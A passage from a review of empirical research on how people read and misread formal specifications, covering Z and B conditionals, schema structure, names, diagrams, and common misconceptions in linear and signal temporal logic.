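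The experiments can't fully separate the effect of the notation from that of the participants' training, because Vinter and colleagues compared their results with published studies of the general population and did not give trained Z readers the same problems in English. They acknowledge that their participants may have done well in some areas because of their background rather than the notation. Still, they started from a theory about why people make errors, which was unusual in the field. In *Preliminary Guidelines for Empirical Research in Software Engineering*, Kitchenham, Pfleeger and colleagues (2001) complain that many software engineering experiments test hypotheses with no theory behind them, and cite this work as a good example of research that starts from one.

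### Predicting which formulas mislead

People who had used Z for longer made fewer errors with "if". Accuracy correlated with years of experience (0.41) and self-rated expertise (0.45). This may be partly because people who reason well are more likely to keep using Z. Nearly all the participants across the experiments had studied formal logic, so the results provide little evidence about whether taking a logic course improves accuracy.

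Vinter and colleagues used the results to build a model of how likely a given reader is to draw a given inference correctly. They hoped that authors of specifications could use it to find misleading formulas and rewrite them. For conditionals it comes to a sum:

log-odds of a right answer = 2.38 + content + inference + expertise

The model predicts the probability of a correct answer as e^z / (1 + e^z), where z is a total that depends on the content, the type of inference and the reader's expertise. Realistic content adds 0 to z, and abstract content subtracts 0.88. Modus ponens adds 2.92, denying the antecedent 0.86, modus tollens 0.70 and affirming the consequent 0. (A "denying the antecedent" question invites that fallacy, and the reader answers correctly by resisting it.) Being an expert adds 0, being proficient subtracts 0.02 and being a novice subtracts 1.78. The table shows the model's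 predictions.

| Inference | Expert, realistic | Expert, abstract | Novice, realistic | Novice, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | over 99% | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| Denying the antecedent | 96% | 91% | 81% | 64% |
| Modus tollens | 96% | 90% | 79% | 60% |
| Affirming the consequent | 92% | 82% | 65% | 43% |

Adding self-rated expertise improved the model most, followed by the type of inference and then the content. Adding negation did not significantly improve it. Novices did worse than proficient users, who did about as well as experts. This suggests that some experience with Z matters a good deal, but there is no sign that people keep improving after they reach proficiency.

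The paper illustrates the model with a guided missile. One rule is `current ≠ target ⇒ report = Miss`, meaning that if the missile is not at its target, the report is "Miss". The reader is also told that the report is "Hit", and should conclude by modus tollens that the missile is at its target. Under the model, an expert has a 4.4% chance of failing to do so. The paper then rewrites the rule as `report = Hit ⇒ current = target`, which is equivalent because "Hit" and "Miss" are the only possible reports. The reader now needs only modus ponens, and the predicted failure rate drops to 0.5%.

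For a novice, the paper's figures fall from about 40% to 2.9%, but part of this improvement comes from the names, because the first version uses single letters and the rewritten version uses realistic names. With realistic names in both versions, the model's prediction falls from 21% to 2.9%, still a large improvement for such a small change.

However, the rewritten rule makes only one question easier to answer. A reader who wants to know what the system reports when the missile is off target could apply modus ponens to the original rule, but needs modus tollens for the rewritten one. An author who doesn't know which question a reviewer will ask can't choose the easier form. Stating the rule both ways might help, but it would make the specification longer.

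The missile example also contains a slip. As printed, the fact concerns `report′`, the report after the operation, but the rule concerns `report`, the report before it, and nothing connects the two. Read strictly, the specification therefore doesn't imply that the missile is at its target. The slip doesn't affect the model's arithmetic, but it is easy to miss because the intended meaning is so obvious.

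Vinter and colleagues checked the model only against the answers they had used to build it. It classified 87.8% of them correctly, but about 85% of the answers were right, so predicting "right" every time would have done almost as well. By another measure, the model accounted for 18% of the variation. It also has no term for differences between individuals with the same expertise rating, although each person supplied 16 answers. That may be why content was clearly significant in the model but not as a main effect in the analysis of variance. Vinter (1998) calls the model tentative in *Evaluating formal specifications*. Its ranking of the inferences is believable because it broadly agrees with earlier findings in psychology, but the exact percentages need testing on new readers.

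### From single inferences to a review

Reviewing a whole specification could be easier or harder than answering these questions. Extra time alone probably won't prevent the errors, since the participants already had as much as they wanted. But they had little reason to use it, and someone approving a reactor's specification might try harder.

The question format also gave participants help that a reviewer lacks. Each item pointed to a particular inference and offered "nothing" as a possible answer, whereas a reviewer has to think to ask whether the library can block somebody with no overdue books. Errors can also accumulate. If a review depends on ten inferences and the reader gets each one right 85% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is about 20%. At the 98% accuracy that participants reached on modus ponens, it is about 82%. These figures assume that errors are independent,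 but in practice novices make more of them, so an experienced reviewer should do better than the first figure suggests.

Vinter and colleagues warn that project teams may miss systematic errors during walk-throughs and peer review, because colleagues may make the same errors. The pilot task is an extreme case, because none of its participants translated the formula correctly. But the experiments tested people separately, so they can't show how often discussion would have led someone to change a wrong answer.

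A program that searches for counterexamples could help more, because it could immediately produce the red rectangle and show that the shape need not have been a circle. But a reviewer who is sure that the answer is "a circle" has no reason to run it.

Most of the industrial users of formal methods whom Snook (2001) interviewed for *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification* did not think that software developers had trouble understanding formal specifications. Snook's experiment also suggested that Z was no harder to understand than program code. Both findings are compatible with the Hertfordshire results, since people misread code too, and users may not notice their own wrong inferences.

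The experiments may differ most from real specifications in the length of their formulas. Vinter and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept and had not yet tested formulas with several layers of nesting. There is some evidence that nesting makes errors more common. *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) found that students answered 83% of questions about a single implication correctly, but only 66% when one implication contained another.

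## Whether structure, comments and diagrams make Z and B specifications easier to understand

The Hertfordshire experiments mostly tested a formula or two at a time. A real specification contains many formulas, and its author must decide how to arrange them, what to name things and how much to explain in English. From the 1990s to the 2010s, several research groups tested whether these choices matter. They usually wrote one specification in several equivalent forms, asked people questions about it and compared the marks. Most questions tested whether people understood the specification, and very few asked them to judge whether it was correct.

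### Splitting a specification into schemas

In *The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications* (1997), Finney, Fedorec and Fenton wrote three versions of a Z specification for an office telephone directory. The first was 121 lines long and put nearly everything in a single schema. The second used six main schemas of about 20 lines each, and the third used 18 small ones. Splitting the specification meant repeating some material, so the second and third versions were longer, at 159 and 165 lines.

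In the 18-schema version, the operation that removes a person looks like this, slightly simplified:

```
DeletePerson
    the directory, before and after; name?; resp!
    ---------------------------------------------
    name? ∈ dom phone
    phone′ = phone \ {name? ↦ phone name?}
    addr′ = addr \ {name? ↦ addr name?}
    location′ = location
    resp! = ok
```

The question mark labels an input. `phone` links people to their numbers, and the first formula requires the person to have a number. The next two formulas remove the person's number and office. `location` links each phone to an office, and the fourth formula leaves `location` unchanged. In the single-schema version, each operation is one branch of a long chain of "or"s, and the reader has to match brackets to see which lines belong to that operation.

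The participants were 65 computing students near the end of a 40-hour course in Z. Each had an hour to answer 20 questions about one version of the specification. The researchers used earlier grades to balance the three groups. Some questions asked students to find a line or explain a symbol, and others asked them to relate a formula to the directory or write a new feature.

| Version | Students | Average mark out of 60 |
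|---|---|---|
| One schema | 23 | 20.5 |
| Six schemas | 23 | 26.7 |
| 18 schemas | 19 | 27.5 |

In simple pairwise tests, both split versions did significantly better than the single schema. Because making three comparisons raises the risk of a chance difference, Finney and colleagues also applied Tukey's test, which required a gap of 6.63 marks for significance. The 18-schema version beat the single schema by 6.95 marks, but the six-schema version beat it by only 6.13. They nevertheless report in the main text that Tukey's test confirmed both results.

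Finney and colleagues saw no advantage in splitting schemas further once they were down to about 20 lines. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two split versions runs from 5.0 marks in favour of six schemas to 6.8 in favour of 18. Since 6.8 marks is more than the gain from one schema to six, the experiment doesn't settle whether further splitting helps. Twenty lines is a sensible length for a schema, but there is little evidence for it as a target.

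Speed also affected the marks, because several students ran out of time before the last questions. The average student earned less than half the marks even with the better versions.

In *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification*, Finney (1998) later compared the marks with the students' earlier grades. The correlation was 0.78 for the single long schema, 0.39 for six schemas and 0.60 for 18. Finney suggests that only the strongest students could cope with the long schema. This is plausible, but with 16 or 17 students in each comparison, the differences between the correlations could be due to chance. Finney also rated the difficulty of each question in advance, from finding a line (easiest) to writing new Z (hardest), and found no obvious relationship between these ratings and the marks.

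### Names and comments

Finney's thesis also describes earlier experiments on a much smaller specification, 15 lines in two schemas, for adding a user to a computer network. Four versions had either meaningful or cryptic names, with or without comments. A fifth had both meaningful names and comments but joined the two schemas into one. In the larger experiment, 147 students each answered three questions about one version. The averages below come from 96 of those students, because many students hadn't recorded complete times.

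| | Cryptic names | Meaningful names |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Comments | 0.84 | 1.71 |
| Comments, schemas joined | not tested | 1.74 |

Only the names had a statistically significant effect on the average mark. Meaningful names may have helped partly by revealing answers. For example, one question asked which set's size gives the number of current users. That set was called `Users` in the meaningful versions and `Net` in the cryptic ones, so a student with a meaningful version could answer correctly from the name without understanding any formula.

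Comments had no significant effect on the average mark, although students who had them were more likely to get all three questions right. Finney cites two studies of program code in which comments did raise marks. In one, with 89 students, meaningful names improved the students' ratings of the code but not their marks. The results probably depend a good deal on which names and comments the experimenters wrote.

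Joining the two schemas into one made no difference to the students' marks, which is unsurprising for a specification of 15 lines. But when students compared all five versions, they tended to rate the joined version as less clear than the same text in two schemas.

Finney concluded that a significant number of aspiring software engineers will never be able to read even the most basic formal specifications, whatever their training. In the first round, 19 of 62 students got every question wrong. But 26 of the 62 had attended only one three-hour lecture on Z, so the result is weak evidence about what more training could achieve.

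The network specification also has a gap that none of the three questions addressed. To add a user, somebody supplies a name and an identity number. The operation succeeds if the name is new and the number is unused, and it produces an error message if the name is taken or no unused numbers remain. The specification doesn't cover the case in which the supplied number is taken but others are free. A student could get full marks without noticing this, because the model answer to "What conditions give rise to error messages?" listed only the two specified error cases.

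### What an operation leaves unsaid

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested 25 students, most of them undergraduates, in the last third of an optional course on specification. The students answered 14 multiple-choice questions without time pressure. In a typical question, they saw a small specification and some input and had to choose the result, so the test measured whether they could work out a specification's behaviour. They did worst on incomplete operations, with 63% of answers right, compared with 89% for symbols. One item that caused trouble was an operation for adding something, whose precondition did not cover every situation.

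Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer suspect that the students read Z as if it were a program. In a program, a variable keeps its value unless an instruction changes it. In Z, if a schema declares that the state may change and then doesn't mention a variable, that variable may take any new value that the state's invariant allows. Without the formula `location′ = location` in `DeletePerson`, removing Jones from the directory could also move Jones's old phone to a different office.

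This formula is missing from the six-schema version of the directory as printed in the 1997 paper, although Finney and colleagues describe all three versions as functionally identical. One of their sample questions is which line shows that a phone stays in the same office when a person is removed. If the students saw the schema as printed, the six-schema group's version had no such line.

The lower score on incomplete operations matters because readers can look up a symbol they don't recognise, whereas a missing formula gives them nothing to look up. A reader who assumes the missing part out of programming habit will think an incomplete specification is complete.

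Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer advise authors to make every operation total, which means stating what happens in every situation. This seems sensible, but they infer it from the low score on incomplete operations and don't report comparing complete and incomplete versions of the same operation. A reviewer also still has to check that the author has followed the advice. Rewriting "if A then B" as "not A, or B", by contrast, made almost no difference to the students' scores.

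In their second questionnaire, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer gave students a description in ordinary language and a Z specification, and asked whether the specification represented the description correctly. This was closer to a real review, but they report only which styles the students preferred, not how often the students' answers were right. The students liked some of the styles that textbooks recommend, and Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer took this as a sign that those styles are easier to understand.

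### Diagrams and tables

Other experiments suggest that people's preference for a notation is a poor guide to how well they perform with it. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues (2007) tested UML-B, which combines B with diagrams from the Unified Modeling Language (UML). B is a textual specification language with tools for proving that a design meets its specification, and UML is widely used by programmers to sketch designs. UML-B diagrams show the objects in a system and their possible states, with B formulas attached.

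Forty-one students took part, 27 in their third year and 14 on master's courses. Each answered five questions about one system in UML-B and five about a different system in plain B. About half started with UML-B and the rest with B. The plain B versions filled five pages each. The UML-B versions had one class diagram with four classes, and two state diagrams with two states each. The main measure was marks per minute, which combines accuracy with speed.

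| Group | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| UML-B first | 0.74 (UML-B) | 0.73 (B) |
| B first | 0.60 (B) | 0.76 (UML-B) |

This arrangement, known as a crossover, makes it possible to separate the effect of the diagrams from the effect of going second. The group that began with UML-B gained practice but lost the diagrams, while the other group gained both:

practice − diagrams = 0.73 − 0.74 = −0.01

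practice + diagrams = 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.16

Subtracting the first line from the second and halving the result gives the diagrams' effect as 0.085 marks per minute, about 13% of the average for plain B. "Practice" includes any difference in difficulty between the two systems. The calculation also assumes that seeing one notation first doesn't change how well people read the other, which a break of a few minutes can't guarantee.

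The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of UML-B over plain B is 0.01 to 0.16 marks per minute. For the question that asked students to modify the specification, it is 0.03 to 0.50. Razali and colleagues conclude that UML-B could be up to 16% easier overall and 50% easier for modification, but they read marks per minute as percentages. Relative to the averages for plain B, the upper limits are about 24% and over 70%, and the lower limits are only a few per cent. The diagrams probably helped, but the intervals are too wide to establish by how much.

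Marks per minute is also an awkward measure for studying review. A reader who earns 12 marks in 12 minutes scores higher than one who earns 18 marks in 24 minutes, but the slower reader understood more. When someone is approving a specification for a railway, understanding matters more than speed.

Of the 34 students who gave a preference, 15 chose plain B, ten chose UML-B and nine chose both. They had about nine hours of teaching on B and one hour on UML-B, so familiarity may explain why more of them chose plain B. Of the eight students who missed the hour on UML-B, seven still scored faster with UML-B, though five preferred plain B.

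Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson (2002), in *Investigating the readability of state-based formal requirements specification languages*, studied notations that describe an aerospace system as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Twelve graduate students, half from computer science and half from aeronautics, answered questions about equivalent specifications that differed in one feature at a time. The session lasted about three to four hours. The researchers marked answers as right, partly right or wrong and did not time them.

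One feature was hierarchy, which groups several states inside a larger one. In a diagram of a traffic light, for example, a box labelled "On" can enclose green, yellow and red. A single arrow from this box to "Off" means the light can switch off from any of the three colours. All 12 students said hierarchical specifications were easier to read than flat ones, which need a separate arrow from each state. But half of them misread the hierarchical version without realising it, and did not make the same errors with the flat one. The sample was small, however.

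Zimmerman and colleagues also compared four ways of writing the conditions that change an aircraft's speed mode: English, logical formulas, diagrams of logic gates and tables. Nine students ranked the tables as most readable, and seven ranked the formulas last. However, most answers were right in every format, so the evidence for tables is mainly that students preferred them. The clearest problem with the formulas was in editing them, where four students made mistakes, mainly with mismatched brackets.

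### Z compared with program code

People who propose reviewing specifications instead of code need specifications to be at least as readable as code. *Experimental comparison of the comprehensibility of a Z specification and its implementation* (Snook and Harrison, 2004) tested this with a Z specification of vehicles moving through a road network and a Java program that did the same thing. Snook's thesis gives the details. Thirty-six second-year students were randomly assigned one of the two versions, both without comments, and asked to describe what the system did. A marker who didn't know which version each student had read awarded a mark for each of 22 points, such as that two vehicles can't occupy the same position.

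The Z readers averaged 8.3 marks and the Java readers 8.8. They also scored at similar rates, 0.49 marks per minute for Z and 0.46 for Java. With 18 people in each group, Snook could be 95% confident only that the average score for Z is at least 75% of the score for Java, so Z could still have a moderate disadvantage.

Snook gave the Z and the Java the same structure to make the comparison fair. Experienced users of formal methods remarked that the Z looked derived from the code. The shared structure makes the study a good comparison of notations but a less useful test of the proposal to review specifications, because a specification can normally leave out much of the detail that a program needs.

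After the experiment, Snook found three errors in the Z. Two were trivial, but the third was a schema for choosing a road that other schemas used as if it were a function. None of the 18 readers commented on any of them. Snook assumes that they worked out the intended meaning, which is probably right, since their marks didn't suffer noticeably. In a review, that would still count as missing the errors. But nobody had asked these students to look for mistakes, and a type checker can find this kind automatically, so the result is weak evidence about how well a careful reviewer would do.

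### How short the specifications were

The table shows how much people had to read and how the experimenters measured understanding. None of the experiments reports how often readers found errors they were looking for.

| Experiment | Specification | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finney, names and comments | 15 lines of Z | Right answers, time, clarity ratings |
| Finney and colleagues, structure | 121 to 165 lines of Z | Right answers within an hour |
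| Snook and Harrison | Under three pages of Z | Points described, marks per minute |
| Razali and colleagues | Five pages of B, or the UML-B equivalent | Marks per minute, preferences |
| Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer | A small specification for each question | Right answers, time, preferences |
| Zimmerman and colleagues | Small parts of aerospace systems | Right answers, preferences |

Splitting up a 15-line specification made no detectable difference, but splitting up a 121-line one probably helped. Structure may therefore matter more as specifications grow, although the two experiments used different systems and questions. Length alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since participants who read the longest version of the telephone directory specification got the highest average mark.

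Finney and colleagues argue that their results are relevant to large systems because engineers should divide these into pieces about the size of the specifications they tested anyway. But a reviewer also has to understand how the pieces fit together, and dividing a specification can make that harder. Zimmerman and colleagues tested macros, which name a piece of logic so that the rest of the specification can refer to it. When students could choose, 11 of the 12 used the version without macros, and students complained that macros made them flip between pages. These examples were small, whereas the logic that controls the modes of a single flight management system might fill hundreds of pages, according to Zimmerman and colleagues.

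## What students and researchers misread in linear temporal logic

The specifications in the Z and B experiments could run to several pages. A specification in linear temporal logic (LTL) may be a single line with two or three operators, yet people who know the logic still misread it. Greenman and colleagues began their study after two of them attended a research talk on planning robots' movements with LTL. The speaker's short opening tutorial contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed.

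### The four operators

Many of the study's questions concern a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Suppose the lights behave like this:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and every later state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on | Red | Red | Red and Blue | Blue |

LTL has four main operators, which textbooks usually write as G, F, X and U.

| Formula | What it requires | Does this trace satisfy it? |
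|---|---|---|
| `always Red` | Red is on in every state | No, Red is off from state 4 |
| `eventually Blue` | Blue is on in at least one state, now or later | Yes, in state 3 |
| `next Red` | Red is on in the next state | Yes, in state 2 |
| `Red until Blue` | Blue comes on at some point, and Red is on in every state before that | Yes |

A formula without any of these operators is about the first state only, so the trace satisfies `Red` but not `Blue`.

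The exact definition of "until" matters for what follows. A trace satisfies `x until y` if

there is a state j in which y holds, and x holds in every state i with i < j

In the example, j is 3. The definition puts no condition on x from state j onwards, so Red can stay on in state 3, as it does here.

### Four rounds of questions

In the first round, in spring 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote 177 translation questions for one another and gave 1,787 answers. Greenman and colleagues chose the questions that exposed the most misunderstandings, tidied them and used them in three more rounds.

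Round 2 involved 57 students on the following year's course, who had completed four lectures on LTL, a lab and two assignments. Round 3 involved 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. Because the researchers were volunteers, each answered only nine random questions. In round 4, 11 students thought aloud while answering questions about a robotic locomotive's engine, door and headlight instead of three coloured lights.

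| Group | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| Round 3, 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| Round 4, 11 students | 24% | 47% |

The researchers' 15% comes from only 87 answers, so their eight-point lead in reading over the round 2 students could be due to chance. Their lead in writing is less likely to be due to chance.

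Reading formulas was easier than writing them in every round, but the marking may explain part of the difference. Markers would find no error in a word-for-word translation of `Red until Blue`, even if the person who wrote it misunderstood `until`.

One question avoided this problem by asking for a translation of `(Red until Blue) and always Red`. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) show three answers to it in the slides for a talk on the study.

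| Translation | What the reader believes about "until" |
|---|---|
| "Red is always on" | Blue never has to come on |
| "Red is always on and Blue is eventually on" | The correct meaning |
| "This statement can never be satisfied" | Red has to go off when Blue comes on |

Writing is also harder because the writer has to supply operators that ordinary English leaves out. In round 2, mistakes about an unstated "always" appeared in 47 of the 285 formulas students wrote, but in only 13 of their 285 translations into English. Misunderstandings of "until" appeared much more often in the translations than in the formulas, so the lower overall error rate for reading doesn't mean reading is easier for every operator.

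### Believing that the second event never has to happen

A trace in which Red is on forever and Blue never comes on violates `Red until Blue`. Half of the round 2 students and nine of the 11 in round 4 showed signs of believing otherwise. Greenman and colleagues classified 64 errors on round 2 questions about traces and attributed 29 of them to this belief.

Two researchers' answers to the trace questions showed the same misunderstanding. Each researcher saw only about half of these questions, so perhaps 14 of the 29 saw any given one. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but these answers show that experience with LTL doesn't always remove the misunderstanding.

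These readers gave "until" the meaning of a separate operator, "weak until". The mistake is easy to make because "until" can have either meaning in everyday English. If a parent says "no cookies until your homework is done", a child who does no homework and eats no cookies has arguably obeyed. The formula `(not Cookie) until HomeworkDone` is false in that case because it requires the homework to be done eventually. If the parent only wanted to stop cookies before homework, the formula is the wrong specification, and a reviewer who reads "until" as "weak until" will approve it.

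People might also accept a trace that violates a formula because they tend to answer "yes", but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, since students in round 2 explained their answers in writing and those in round 4 did so aloud.

### Believing that the first condition has to stop

Other readers thought `Red until Blue` requires Red to go off when Blue comes on. They would reject the trace at the start of this section, because both lights are on in state 3. In round 2, this belief appeared in nine answers about traces and 15 translations into English. One researcher's answer to each kind of question showed it.

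Everyday English encourages this belief too. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk about teaching LTL, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) give the example "the robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most people would expect the motor to stop on arrival. The formula `On until ((not On) and Arrived)` guarantees this, but the shorter `On until Arrived` also allows the motor to keep running after the robot arrives. A reader who thinks "until" switches the motor off won't notice the difference.

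None of the formulas participants wrote showed clear evidence of this misconception. Greenman and colleagues recognised that they needed a category for it only after they had classified the formulas and moved on to the English answers. A study that only asked people to write formulas would therefore have missed an error that matters to reviewers.

### Adding or dropping "always"

The formula `Red implies next next next Red` has no "always" in front, so it applies only to the first state. If Red is on then, it must be on three states later. Many people read it as a rule about every state, "whenever Red is on, it is on again three states later". A trace where Red is off in state 1, on in state 2 and off forever afterwards satisfies the formula, because Red is off at the start, but violates the rule.

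Eight students in round 2, four researchers and four of the 11 students in round 4 made this kind of mistake with the formula. Each researcher saw three of the five reading questions, so about 17 researchers would have seen this one, and roughly a quarter of them got it wrong.

People more often added an operator such as "always" than left one out when translating formulas into English, but did the opposite when translating English into formulas. Both errors are consistent with the belief that a formula applies at all times unless it says otherwise. This makes review less reliable, because an author who forgets "always" and a reviewer who mentally supplies it will wrongly agree that the formula is correct.

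Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, suggests that the belief comes from English rather than from confusion about the logic. "The door will open when you approach" can describe one occasion or how the door generally behaves, and listeners use context to tell which is meant. Gordon reanalysed the wrong formulas from rounds 3 and 4 and found that known features of English could explain 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25. Most of these involved a missing "always".

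Three of the researchers' mistakes fit the habit of reading "and" as "and then". For "the red light is on in exactly one state", one researcher wrote `(not Red) until (Red and always (not Red))`. No trace can satisfy this, because the part after "until" requires Red to be on and off in the same state. Adding "next" before "always" would have corrected the formula.

Gordon classified the mistakes alone, with access to the correct answers, and acknowledges that some may have been random slips. The explanation is still plausible, since the same few mistakes recur so often. Gordon also assumes that people reviewing machine-written formulas will struggle in much the same ways as people writing their own. The results for "always" support this, but the belief that the first condition of an "until" has to stop being true appeared only when people read formulas.

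### A formula that fits the example people have in mind

Readers can also misjudge a formula because they think only of the typical case. Eight people in the study translated `always (Red implies (next (not Red) and next next Red))` as saying that Red blinks forever. The formula does require Red to keep blinking once it has come on, but it also accepts a panel whose red light never comes on. Greenman and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, and think that asking readers for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it might have prevented the error.

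A similar mistake was common when people tried to write that Red is on in exactly one state. Twelve students in round 2, three in round 4 and at least two researchers wrote a formula like this:

`eventually (Red and next always (not Red))`

The formula requires a state where Red is on, followed only by states where it is off. It accepts a trace in which Red is on in states 1 and 3 and off in every other state, because state 3 meets this requirement. The people who wrote these formulas seem to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first state where Red is on. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and in research talks, so evidently both expert writers and expert readers can miss it.

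### What experts got wrong on traces that end

Program runs and business processes usually end, so some researchers use LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. It has the same operators, but "always" covers only the states up to the end, and `next Red` is false in the last state because no state follows it. In 2024, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues published a follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, with more than 3,000 answers from five surveys.

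Two of the surveys went to students taking a course on self-programming agents at a British university. A third went to people at a research symposium on finite-trace logics, and possibly some of their colleagues. The last two went to one group of American students in an embedded systems course, one before any lecture on LTL and the other after a lecture. These students answered questions about ordinary LTL only.

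| Group | Wrong about traces | Wrong when describing formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 (22 people) | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| British students, 2024 (18) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium (24) | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| American students, before the lecture (31) | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| American students, after the lecture (24) | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the question sets and the participants' preparation differed. The British students had just had lectures on both logics and had practised on the earlier LTL questions. The symposium attendees got 15 minutes and no explanation of LTLf, and only 11 of the respondents claimed to know it well. The symposium results therefore don't show that experts understand the logic less well than students.

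The experts' most common writing error was again the formula for "exactly once" that lets Red come on earlier. Four experts wrote it, out of the about ten who would have received that question, since each expert saw only two of the five writing questions. Three symposium answers also reflected the mistaken belief that the second event in an "until" never has to happen.

Other errors came from forgetting that the trace ends. Four people, including one from the symposium, said that `Red and not next Blue` means the second state must not be blue, which assumes that a second state exists. A trace consisting of a single red state also satisfies the formula, because `next Blue` is false there.

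The blinking formula is a more serious trap. If Red is on in any state of a finite trace, the formula requires it to be on again two states later, and every two states after that, without end. No finite trace can do this, so in LTLf the formula means that Red never comes on. Seven people, one of them from the symposium, still described it as blinking or otherwise missed this consequence. A reviewer therefore has to know which version of the logic a tool uses, because the formula is written the same way in LTL and LTLf.

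Teaching seems to remove some errors more easily than others. Several of the American students thought `next next next Blue` means Blue stays on for the next three states, when it refers only to the third state from now. Some students had made the same error in round 1 of the first study, after little teaching, but Greenman and colleagues found very little sign of it in later rounds.

The researchers identified the misconceptions by classifying wrong answers themselves. Two of them tested their agreement on 26 answers to the finite-trace survey and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. They left many other answers unclassified because they couldn't tell what had gone wrong. All the formulas in both studies were very short, and participants had no real system to work with and were not supposed to use a model checker. Such a tool might have caught some of their errors, though it would not catch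 an error that appears in both the system and its specification.

### A tutor built from the misconceptions

The same research group turned its catalogue of misconceptions into a free online tutor, which Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. The tutor generates a random formula and then alters it in ways that match known misconceptions. For example, one question might ask for a formula meaning that if the engine is on at any moment, the headlight must be on at that moment or later. The options could include these:

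| Formula | Misconception |
|---|---|
| `always (Engine implies eventually Headlight)` | None, this is correct |
| `Engine implies eventually Headlight` | "Always" goes without saying |
| `always (Engine implies Headlight)` | "Eventually" goes without saying |

When a learner picks a wrong option, the tutor immediately displays a trace that shows why the option is wrong. After five wrong answers, it also explains the learner's most likely misconception in general terms. The tutor chooses later questions using an estimate of what the learner misunderstands. It keeps updating this estimate and gives more weight to recent mistakes.

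By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's questions and got 23% wrong. The most common problem was again an unstated "always", which matched 29% of the wrong answers. The 2025 paper doesn't measure how much people learned from the tutor. A falling error rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because the tutor gives people more of the questions they find difficult.

In their 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues used a model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the student, the difficulty of the formula and the number of questions already answered. Such a model can show whether people improve as they practise. Researchers would have to randomly assign learners to the tutor or to ordinary exercises to find out whether the tutor works better.

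The tutor also has no exercises in translating formulas into English. Prasad and colleagues left these out because a program can't reliably mark the answers, and because people had done well at this task in the earlier study. Learners practise reading formulas when they check traces, but nobody has shown that this makes them better at judging whether a formula matches an intent.

### Whether another notation helps

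Some errors came from the keyword `after`. The students in round 2 used Electrum, a version of LTL that writes "next" as `after`. In English, "after" connects two events, so some students wrote `Red after (not Red)`. Electrum silently inserts an "and" between two terms separated by a space, so it accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. The maintainers of Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends, agreed to allow this unwritten "and" only at line breaks, so that the mistake produces an error message. The course changed the keyword to `next_state`, and later answers suggest that this helped.

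Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, compared LTL with property specification patterns and Event Processing Language. Property specification patterns are templates for common requirements. For instance, a pattern might express `always (Alarm implies eventually Reset)` as "Reset responds to Alarm". Event Processing Language is a language for monitoring streams of events. Its users write queries that specify which sequences of events make a property become true or false.

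Czepa and Zdun ran two controlled experiments with 216 participants in total, and randomly assigned each person to one of three notations. Participants understood property specification patterns best, Event Processing Language second best and LTL worst. The differences were statistically significant, and the second experiment reproduced them.

*Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language and property specification patterns* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) reports a companion experiment that asked 215 participants to write specifications instead. They again did best overall with the patterns, although more advanced users seemed to do equally well with the event processing language.

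In the capture-the-flag study, by contrast, replacing symbols with English made no significant difference. Readers of a word-for-word translation still have to work out how "always", "implies" and "eventually" combine, whereas a pattern names the whole combination. That could explain why patterns helped, though neither experiment tested this directly. Patterns cover only common requirements, so an unusual one may still need a formula.

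A pattern written in familiar words can mislead people just as "until" can. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested how well people understood HanforPL, a pattern language for writing requirements, in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*. People understood the commonly used patterns well, but the researchers concluded that a match between a pattern's formal and intuitive meanings "can not simply be assumed".

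## Checking robot behaviour against signal temporal logic

Some robots now plan their movements from temporal logic, so the people responsible for them have a practical reason to read it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, describes two main ways to produce a robot's specification. A person can supply it, either as a formula or in a friendlier form, such as ordinary English that a language model translates, or a program can learn it from examples of good and bad behaviour. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that works out a robot's movements from a translated formula, so somebody has to check whether the translation expresses what the user wanted.

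Siu and colleagues ran a capture-the-flag experiment to test whether people can do this sort of inspection. The experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), and some participants had no training in formal logic.

### Time bounds

STL differs from LTL in two ways. Its basic statements compare numbers, and its operators have time limits.

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `always[0,10] (speed < 2)` | The speed is below 2 at every moment from time 0 to time 10 |
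| `eventually[5,8] (x = 4)` | x equals 4 at some moment from time 5 to time 8 |
| `always[0,10] (battery < 20 implies eventually[0,3] (current > 0))` | Whenever the battery is below 20 between time 0 and time 10, the robot charges within the next three time units |

`always[a,b] φ` holds at time t if φ holds at every time from t + a to t + b. The inner limits in the last formula therefore count from the moment the battery is low, not from the start. If the battery is low at time 10, the robot has until time 13 to start charging.

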